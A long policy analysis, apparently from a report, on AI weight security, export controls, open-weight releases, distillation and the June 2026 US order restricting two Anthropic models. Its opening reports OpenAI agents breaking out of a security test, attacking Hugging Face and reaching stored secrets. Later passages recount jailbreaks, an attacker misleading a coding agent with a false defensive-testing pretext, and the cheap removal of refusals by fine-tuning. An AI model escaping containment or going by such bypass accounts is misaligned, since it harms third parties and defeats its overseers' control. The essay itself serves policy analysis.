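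RAND's five classes of attacker are all human, but in July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. OpenAI is not known to have lost any weights, but developers now have to protect weights against the models themselves, which work inside the company's network and act faster than people.

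### The first export control on weights

Governments could also treat the transfer of weights as an export. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025) was the first attempt, and it set a threshold of 10^26 training operations for closed models. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that officials wanted to keep such models from people who might use them for chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and human rights abuses.

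According to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), companies needed a licence to send these weights anywhere except to users in a few allied countries, and BIS would refuse by default. The rule also covered models that foreigners trained abroad on chips subject to American controls, so a Chinese company would have needed American permission to give a model it had trained on such chips to another Chinese company inside China. It is hard to see how BIS would have detected such a transfer, let alone punished it.

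The exemption for open-weight models also covered closed models less powerful than the best open one. As open models improved, fewer closed models would have needed a licence. Better training methods would also have made the threshold less effective.

BIS never enforced the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, arguing that the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with other countries (Mondaq, *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*). The text stayed in the regulations, and BIS could have revived the control on weights without notice, according to a July 2026 article on Mondaq, which republishes legal commentary. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the announcement that BIS would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which BIS should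 have submitted to Congress. According to Holland & Knight, BIS removed the weights entry and the provision on models trained abroad in its rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

Even if BIS had enforced the rule, it would probably have had little effect on theft. It bound a handful of companies that already had strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, and thieves would have ignored its licence requirement. It would have mattered more for legal deals, such as an American company's plan to run its model from a data centre abroad. When officials wanted to restrict two new Anthropic models in June 2026, they sent the company letters about who could use the models and reportedly relied on other legal powers.

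One restriction on weights remains in the rules on chips. The January 2026 rule that lets Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer weights trained on them. BIS would struggle to check whether they keep this promise, since a breach involves moving a file within China.

### After an open release

Moonshot let people use Kimi K3 from 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model trailed the best closed models in tests on browser flaws. The institutes also tested it on a 32-step attack across a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

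| Result | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the 32-step attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on the browser-flaw test, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The Decoder points out that the testers gave the model a foothold inside the network and that nobody was defending it, which made it an easy target in some ways. The result shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes break through a small, badly protected network by itself, which is much easier than breaking into a bank. But one success in ten attempts is enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

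The institutes could warn people about Kimi K3, but they could not stop Moonshot, a company in Beijing, from publishing it. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, which allows other companies to run the model on their own machines. The licence gives Moonshot grounds to sue a business that breaks the terms, but does little against anonymous users.

The developer of a closed model can notice that a customer is planning an attack, close the account and improve the model's safeguards. With an open-weight model, each user decides which safeguards to keep. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the refusals from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, using a single graphics chip. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but users can keep running the old one.

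Recalling released weights is hopeless because there are too many copies. By July 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, according to Mondaq, and about 40 per cent of new adapted models on Hugging Face were based on them.

Many of those copies do useful work, including defense. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A developer or government can cut off access to a closed model overnight, but someone who has the file can keep using it. The case against open release is therefore strongest for abilities that help attackers much more than defenders, and it has to be made before release.

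### How far open models lag

An open release does less damage if it comes long after closed models have reached the same abilities, because defenders have had time to prepare. Estimates of the lag between closed and open models vary widely.

| Estimate by | Date | What it compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | November 2024 | Open models in general, on several benchmarks | About a year |
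| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open models in general, on its combined index | About 3 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |

Mondaq reports both of CAISI's figures. The second seems to count time up to the date of the assessment, since the gap between the models' release dates is a little over four months. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

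AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for cyberattack ability, both on narrow skills at four levels of difficulty and on long attacks through simulated networks. According to *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2026), AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk during 2026. The later test of Kimi K3 is a reason for caution about that trend, because it showed a large gap on the hardest task, writing a complete working attack on a browser.

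Epoch's 2025 figure is an average over many models, while CAISI's are for single ones, so the table does not show that the lag fell to 3 months and then rose to 8. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, which makes a follower look closer than it is. All of the estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, but the company may have been using the model internally for months before that, in which case its real lead is longer.

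Guarding a closed model's weights keeps its abilities out of general use only until an open model matches them. If that takes about six months, even perfect security provides only about six months of protection. A state might think a half-year lead worth stealing, especially if it wants the best attack tools before its rivals have fixed their software. A small group would find it far easier to wait for the open release. Laboratory security therefore matters mainly against states, while decisions about open release matter most for small groups. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* similarly argues that Chinese companies' habit of publishing weights is a way for dangerous abilities to reach people who don't work for any state.

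### What someone with the file still needs

A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so holding it in memory requires 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $30,000 per chip, they would cost about $1 million, which is more than most individuals can afford, but renting them at about $3 an hour each would cost roughly $100 an hour. Thirty-five chips is also far below the 758 H100s at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence. A government offering the model to millions of people would need many thousands of chips, so chip controls limit how widely a state can use a stolen model much more than they limit a group with one target.

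Smaller models take far fewer resources to run and adapt. Within about two weeks of the LLaMA leak, a programmer had the smallest version, with 7 billion weights, running on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University adapted the same version to follow instructions for less than $600, most of which they spent on generating training examples with OpenAI's models.

Adapting a model well still takes some skill, which the Stanford researchers had. The user has to choose suitable examples, notice when the training has made the model worse, and connect it to the tools it needs, such as software for scanning a network. Open-weight models come with instructions and free programs for running them, and thousands of people online help beginners. Somebody who stole a closed model would have none of that help. The developer runs the model on software written for the developer's own machines, so the thief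 would first have to work out the model's architecture and write replacement software, which would take a team of experienced engineers.

A stolen model also goes out of date, and the thief would have to steal again or train it further to keep up. This matters little to someone planning one attack with the stolen version. A state that wanted to keep pace with the leading companies would still need its own researchers and chips, or continued access to the developer's network.

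## Is it easier to control access to a running model than to its file?

Customers of a closed AI model send requests over a network, and the developer's servers return the answers as text. Other companies can build the model into their own products through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The developer therefore keeps several powers it would lose by publishing the weights.

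| What the provider can do | What this depends on | How a user might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Accounts, payment details, identity documents | False names; buying through another company |
| Refuse a request | The model's training and automatic filters | Misleading the model; splitting a harmful task into harmless parts |
| Record use | Keeping requests and answers | Spreading the work over many accounts |
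| Withdraw the model | Control of the servers | None, though the user keeps earlier answers |

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the operators told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests, then had it do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The agent broke into a small number of the targets. Identity checks and the model's refusals had not stopped the group, but Anthropic could see what its customers were doing and closed the accounts.

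### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily show powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

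On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was switching off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

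Anthropic explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address gives a rough location and a bank card gives a billing country, but neither shows citizenship. A French engineer working in Chicago looks like any other customer in Chicago. Many people also use the models through cloud companies or other firms' products, so Anthropic may not deal with them directly.

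Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that certain exports now need a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that these letters also don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

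Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and a bipartisan group of House members asked Lutnick to explain them. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

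### The reasons for the order

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for considering the restrictions necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both reports can be right, since he named a danger the law covers but offered no evidence of it.

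Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from unnamed officials and the two sides' later accounts. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The official also said the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

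Anthropic later confirmed that the finding came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in the company and supplies it with computing power. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and reported that several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

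If that is right, an attacker who knew this particular trick lost very little when Fable 5 was blocked. Officials may still have reasonably feared what else the safeguards might let through, since a harmless gap could be the first sign of a dangerous one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so only the safeguards kept the public from using an unusually strong tool for breaking into computers.

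The government has not published an assessment that would settle this. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler later told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. He said that assessing models is the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

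The official who spoke to Axios also argued that the model should stay locked down for a few weeks while the government strengthened its own defences. An 18-day shutdown makes more sense for that purpose than for keeping the model from foreign armies permanently. Nobody outside the government knows how much the agencies did in that time.

### Is answering a question an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users. Particular answers might also be covered, since the rules apply to information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. The order was broader than either because it covered all use of the models.

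Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that export rules cover the use of a running model. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question never sees its weights, architecture or source code, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone does not release a technology. BIS's opinions on rented computing had also led the software industry to treat remote use as outside export law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, partly on these grounds. The government lifted the order a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide the question.

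A weak legal basis did not make the order ineffective. One company controlled the servers and faced criminal penalties, so it complied within hours.

### Vetted users

Developers increasingly make access to a model's abilities depend on who the user is. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme in which security workers who prove their identity get fewer refusals. In April Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to selected companies through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers found them. In June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners.

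The main reason for tiers is that filters cannot reliably tell defenders from attackers. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Suppose users send 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the others. It would block 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Many of the people it blocks will be programmers and security staff, because their work resembles an attack.

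Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that anyone who found a small gap would be more likely to get something harmless than something dangerous. After the Amazon report, the company trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also blocks more routine coding requests. When a request is blocked, the user sees a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. To investigate jailbreaks, Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which some customers dislike.

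These safeguards seem to make misuse difficult but not impossible. Government institutes, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. By the end of June nobody was known to have found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to score jailbreaks, which might have shortened the argument in June. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it.

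Less is known about how well the vetted tiers prevent unauthorised access. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the early version of Mythos after gaining access through one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic said that it was investigating. Every approved organisation has its own employees, suppliers and passwords, so carelessness at any one of them can let outsiders in. Lutnick's June exception also covered the approved organisations' foreign employees, so in practice the government had stopped asking about a user's nationality and was relying on the employer instead.

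### Learning from the answers

Even if a provider keeps a model's weights secret, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. The rival collects the model's replies to many questions and trains its own model on them. These replies might include worked solutions, computer code or judgements about which of two answers is better. No single request has to look suspicious.

American companies have complained about competitors training on their models' outputs since at least January 2025, when OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing so. That April the House Select Committee on the CCP called it highly likely that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Two months later the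 White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign groups, mainly Chinese, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and promised to share information with the American companies. These are allegations from interested parties, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind them.

Distillation is cheap. If those 16 million replies had averaged 1,000 tokens each, then at $15 per million tokens they would have cost $240,000, a tiny fraction of the price of training a leading model.

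But 16 billion tokens would also be tiny compared with a model's original training data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 900 times as many. The rival can therefore use the copied answers to replace part of the later training, in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions, but it still needs a capable model to start with.

In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained weaker open models on ChatGPT's answers. The trained models copied ChatGPT's confident style but were much less accurate. In early 2025, another group started with a stronger open model from Alibaba and trained it on only 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. Alibaba's model probably had most of the ability already,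 and the examples taught it to work for longer before answering.

Safeguards limit what a rival can copy, since a model that refuses to write attack software supplies no examples of it. The rival can still copy general programming skill, which is also useful in attacks. Developers also hide the model's full reasoning, limit how much each account can ask and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. These measures get harder to apply as the number of customers grows, because the questions a rival uses to copy a model can look like those of a busy software company.

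A *Harvard Law Review* essay predicts Commerce will argue that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because a user could extract its abilities through distillation. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

### Objections to the order

Critics objected most to the lack of published criteria. Other developers could not tell which abilities would trigger an order, or what they would have to do to get it lifted. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA.

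Some people were also suspicious of the government's motive for the June order. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order. However, the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the government was not concerned only about Anthropic.

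There is a reasonable case for acting privately and fast, because public consultation takes months and a detailed explanation might teach attackers the jailbreak. These reasons justify the first letter better than they justify having no rules afterwards. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now knew BIS could limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary scheme. Knowing this may encourage them to cooperate, but it also makes the scheme less voluntary.

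Allies had a different complaint. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in friendly countries lost access without warning and usually had no contractual remedy. At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that a country that can "turn off the switch" overnight would damage its own AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them, according to Mondaq. The order treated a French hospital the same as a Chinese intelligence agency, although the legal provision Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate move against them, and that it may have reflected a legitimate security concern. Even so, a hospital that loses its security software is just as exposed when the loss is unintended. Governments at the G7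 also discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The order may also have pushed customers towards open-weight models, which nobody can switch off remotely. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* makes this argument. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls have repeatedly sent buyers to other suppliers, but warns that loose controls let technology leak to rivals. He sees neither option as clearly better.

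Mondaq reports that by mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That is weak evidence about the effect of the June order, because the trend had begun long before it and Chinese models are cheaper. China could restrict its companies' future models too, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, but customers would keep the ones they had already downloaded.

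## How long do controls last, and what do they cost?

Few controls stop a technology for good. In the 1980s, the National Academies' *The Nature of the Problem* said that export control "can be neither perfect nor permanent". It still supported some controls on sales to the Soviet Union, because a rival that cannot copy Western work has to pay for its own research, including the dead ends. But it warned that restrictions could at some point harm the West more than the leaks they prevented would have, and that the harm might not be visible until much later. A government therefore needs some idea of how long a control will delay others and how much harm it will do.

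### How long a rival takes to catch up

A rough calculation gives the time a rival needs to match today's leading AI model. Suppose the rival has 1/k of the leader's computing power, and better methods cut the computation needed for any given ability by a factor of g every year. If the leader's best model took C operations to train, an equally able one will take C/g^t operations t years from now. The rival can perform C/k operations, so it reaches the leader's present ability when g^t = k, which takes ln(k)/ln(g) years.

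A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs 2.1 years if g is 3, Epoch AI's estimate for language models. The wait is shorter at higher estimates of g, which run up to 60.

A realistic value of k is hard to find, but chip performance gives a clue. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) put the performance gap between chips that US rules control and those they don't at 23.6 times, and estimate that recent policy changes shrink it to 3.54 times. Those figures are close to the ratios of the TPP of Nvidia's B300 to that of the H20 and the H200, respectively.

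| Leader's advantage (k) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.54 | 1.2 years | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 10 months | 7 months |
| 23.6 | 2.9 years | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 9 months |

The rows for 3.54 and 23.6 assume that the rival has as many chips as the leader, but slower ones. A rival with fewer chips would wait longer, though the delay grows slowly as k rises. Cutting a rival from a tenth of the leader's computing power to a hundredth would be much harder to enforce and would only double the wait.

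The formula also assumes that the leader makes no further progress. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of falling costs. More people can afford each ability, but the same budget also buys a better model, so the biggest spenders keep finding new abilities first. Suppose the leader starts with ten times the computing power of a rival under chip controls, then doubles it every year while the rival's stays constant. After three years the leader will have 80 times as much, and at g = 3 the rival will need four years to match the leader's newest model.

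Better chips shorten the wait for anyone who can buy them. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, an increase of roughly 1.4-fold a year. At g = 3, a small company free to buy new chips would see the cost of a given ability fall about 4.2-fold a year. With a tenth of the leader's budget, it would be 1.6 years behind. Chip controls take away much of the gain from better chips.

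The leader's progress matters a lot to a state competing with it, but very little to a small group that wants one fixed ability, such as breaking into ordinary office networks. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading companies use the time before others gain the same abilities to build defences, but say this may not work in biology, where attackers may have too great an advantage.

Computing power also limits how many copies of a model someone can run. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 35 H100s, so 100,000 chips could hold about 2,900 copies and 10,000 could hold about 290. A rival with a tenth of the chips would have a tenth as many copies to write code, search for software flaws or read its citizens' messages, even if its model were just as capable. More efficient ways of running models help both sides, so they don't close that gap.

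### When one control fails

A control delays a rival only as long as the rival's quickest way around it takes. If training its own model would take 2.1 years but an equally capable open-weight model appears after about six months, the chip controls have delayed the rival's access to that capability by six months at most.

| What goes wrong | What the rival no longer needs | What still limits it |
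|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes its weights, or a thief copies them | Chips to train that model | Chips to run many copies; the next model |
| A training method leaks | Part of the computation | Chips for the rest |
| A foreign data centre rents out chips | Chips of its own | The owner can end the rental |
| Domestic tools make good chips cheaply | Foreign chips, for training or for use | Its own money, engineers and electricity |

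Good Chinese-made chipmaking tools would undermine the controls most broadly, weakening those on chips, foreign tools and servicing all at once. China's immersion lithography machines are still too few and too unproven to have that effect.

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which train them under American chip controls. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that these controls may slow the companies' future models but cannot stop them from publishing weights they have already trained. China's rules on AI services don't prevent this either, because they apply only to services inside China.

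According to the same paper, the US government's AI Action Plan supports open-weight models while calling for tougher enforcement of the chip rules. American open models may keep foreign users from depending on Chinese ones. But an American company that publishes a leading model gives every rival the result of a training run that the chip rules were meant to make difficult.

The chip controls may even have encouraged Chinese companies to release open models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) draws on policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, patents and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and treats the growth of Chinese open models as a consequence of the restrictions. This is plausible because a company short of chips cannot serve many customers itself, so it loses little by letting them run its model on their own machines.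 But the paper also reports that the US and Chinese governments both favoured open-source AI before the chip controls escalated. Newcomers also often give software away to win users, so the controls may only have strengthened an existing trend.

### Fifteen years of satellite controls

The best-documented costs come from controls on satellites. In the 1990s American companies helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches of American-built satellites, and Congress feared that this had improved China's missiles. From 1999 satellites and their parts came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons, which are stricter than the Commerce Department's export rules.

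The American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05, according to a 2007 study that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) summarises. The study estimated lost foreign sales at an average of $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006.

For the 2014 assessment, the Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 3,780 companies, universities and other organisations. Of the 995 that used the export control system, 35 per cent reported losing sales because of it between 2009 and 2012, for a total of between $988 million and $2 billion. Most of those reporting losses lost less than $2 million each. In another chart, the bureau put space-related sales outside the United States at about $22 billion over those four years, so the reported losses were between 5 and 9 per cent of that.

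The industry's own estimate is much higher. *Statement by AIA President & CEO Marion C. Blakey* puts the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, or about $2 billion a year, along with 9,000 direct jobs annually. Blakey's group, the Aerospace Industries Association, was lobbying to relax the rules.

American suppliers lost many sales because customers did not want the paperwork. Some foreign buyers asked them to leave ITAR parts out of their bids, and foreign manufacturers advertised "ITAR-free" products. One American firm refused to sell magnets to a Canadian maker of satellite components because it found the rules too hard to interpret, even though the customer said the magnets were not controlled. Another respondent described a foreign company that had removed American parts from its satellite so that customers could launch it on a Chinese rocket. This defeated the purpose of the law, and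 American suppliers lost the sale.

These figures have weaknesses. A company that loses a contract may blame the rules when its price was the real reason. Demand for commercial satellites slumped after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, and European manufacturers had been improving for years. Still, 128 respondents said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors, and in 2014 the government returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's rules.

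### What chip companies and researchers lost

Toolmakers expected heavy losses from the October 2022 rules. Lam Research, which earned 30 per cent of its revenue in China, forecast that it would lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023, according to Caixin's *China Chip Gear Ban May Whack $2.5 Billion Off Lam's Revenue* (2022). Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million in a single quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Industry Braces for Heavy Blow From China Export Curbs* (2022). Chinese factories then bought unusually large quantities of the tools still allowed, so these forecasts are a poor guide to the lasting cost. In May 2025, Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in one quarter after the government restricted the H20, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites.

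CSIS's *Collateral Damage* summarises a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that American suppliers dropped Chinese customers targeted by export controls and did not find new ones. The suppliers' revenue, profits, bank credit and employment all fell. But CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence that the controls had reduced their ability to innovate.

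Both findings can be true, since a company can lose customers and still protect its research budget. The AI boom also raised demand for many of these companies' products, which probably hid some of the damage. A complete break with China would have different effects. ITIF, a Washington think tank, models the loss of the whole Chinese market in *Decoupling Risks* (2025) but acknowledges that the actual controls are much narrower.

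The burden on researchers is harder to express in money. In the bureau's space survey, only 46 universities used the export system. About 13 of them (28 per cent) had changed their research spending because of the controls, compared with 9 per cent of companies. Some had avoided projects with foreign universities or foreign staff. One could no longer launch its educational payloads on foreign rockets because its partners did not want to deal with ITAR.

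The Potomac Institute's *The Decline and Fall of the ITAR Empire*, an opinion article, argues for scrapping the rules. It says researchers often obey out of fear because few of them understand the lists. It guesses, without data, that each person who handles ITAR information may bear a quarter of the burden of someone handling secrets, but that a hundred times as many people bear it. On those numbers, the total burden would be 25 times as large. The guess illustrates how a mild rule can impose a larger total burden than a strict one that covers fewer people. The article proposes classifying the information that matters and leaving the rest open, much as the Corson panel preferred.

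### Do controls speed up substitutes?

Critics often argue that controls lead their targets to find ways to do without the controlled item. Sometimes the possibility of losing access is enough to prompt this. The American military runs the satellite navigation system GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, which could make positions wrong by as much as 100 metres. European governments approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002, partly because they did not want to depend on a service that a foreign military could switch off. Galileo has cost more than €10 billion. Chinese accounts often trace China's system, BeiDou, to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when missiles reportedly lost their GPS signal in flight, but the project started in 1994.

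Both substitutes took a long time to build. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, 14 years after its approval, and BeiDou reached full worldwide coverage in 2020, 26 years after work began. The United States kept its advantage for most of that period, but it can no longer deny navigation to ordinary users because most phones can use several systems.

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models gave other governments a similar reason to worry about AI. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that those governments negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models as a fallback. They doubt that more than a handful could train leading models themselves, because two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power. So the practical substitute for most governments is an open-weight model, which they can download in days instead of building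 for 14 years.

The most careful evidence that controls can speed up research in the target country comes from a rule that predates the chip controls. In 2007 BIS restricted sales to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. Its draft rule had covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. After 2007 the affected firms' research spending rose by 49.1 per cent relative to the comparison group, and their patent applications rose by 41.3 per cent. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications in the restricted technologies more than quadrupled.

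The same study also found a lasting loss. The affected firms' imports of the restricted goods fell by 89.5 per cent from the United States and by 55.4 per cent from all countries together, so other foreign sellers did not fill the gap. More patents do not prove that Chinese suppliers could make equally good products. The comparison is also imperfect, because BIS chose which products to drop by their military value, the scale of American sales and their availability elsewhere. The researchers partly addressed this by adjusting for the firms' earlier growth and patenting.

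The controls look more damaging in a study of individual targets. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) studied the Entity List, the American list of foreign organisations that need a licence for almost any American product. They estimate that listing a Chinese firm cuts its revenue by 58 per cent, its employment by 33 per cent and its assets by 36 per cent, although most firms survive. The researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does much of its work for the US government, and they call the list a valuable tool.

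They also cite several studies in which listed firms filed more patents or raised their research intensity, which usually means research spending as a share of revenue. Research intensity can mislead because it rises when revenue falls. If a firm spends 10 on research out of revenue of 100, and its revenue then falls by 58 per cent, its research intensity rises from 10 to 24 per cent without any extra research. This doesn't explain the increase in patents, which may well reflect real effort.

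Since 2022, substitution has been most visible in older kinds of chip. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers have turned to domestic suppliers, partly as a precaution against further restrictions. Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half the world total. But low yields and missing tools still limit Huawei's output of advanced chips. Cremean judges that controls on AI hardware have at best marginal short-term benefits and may be counterproductive overall. That seems too pessimistic about tools, since China still has no production EUV machine seven years after the Dutch government withheld the first one.

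Controls can discourage innovation as well as provoke it. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields, compared with other fields. Chinese companies in those fields also filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because a shrinking American market gave them less reason to innovate.

### What would have happened anyway?

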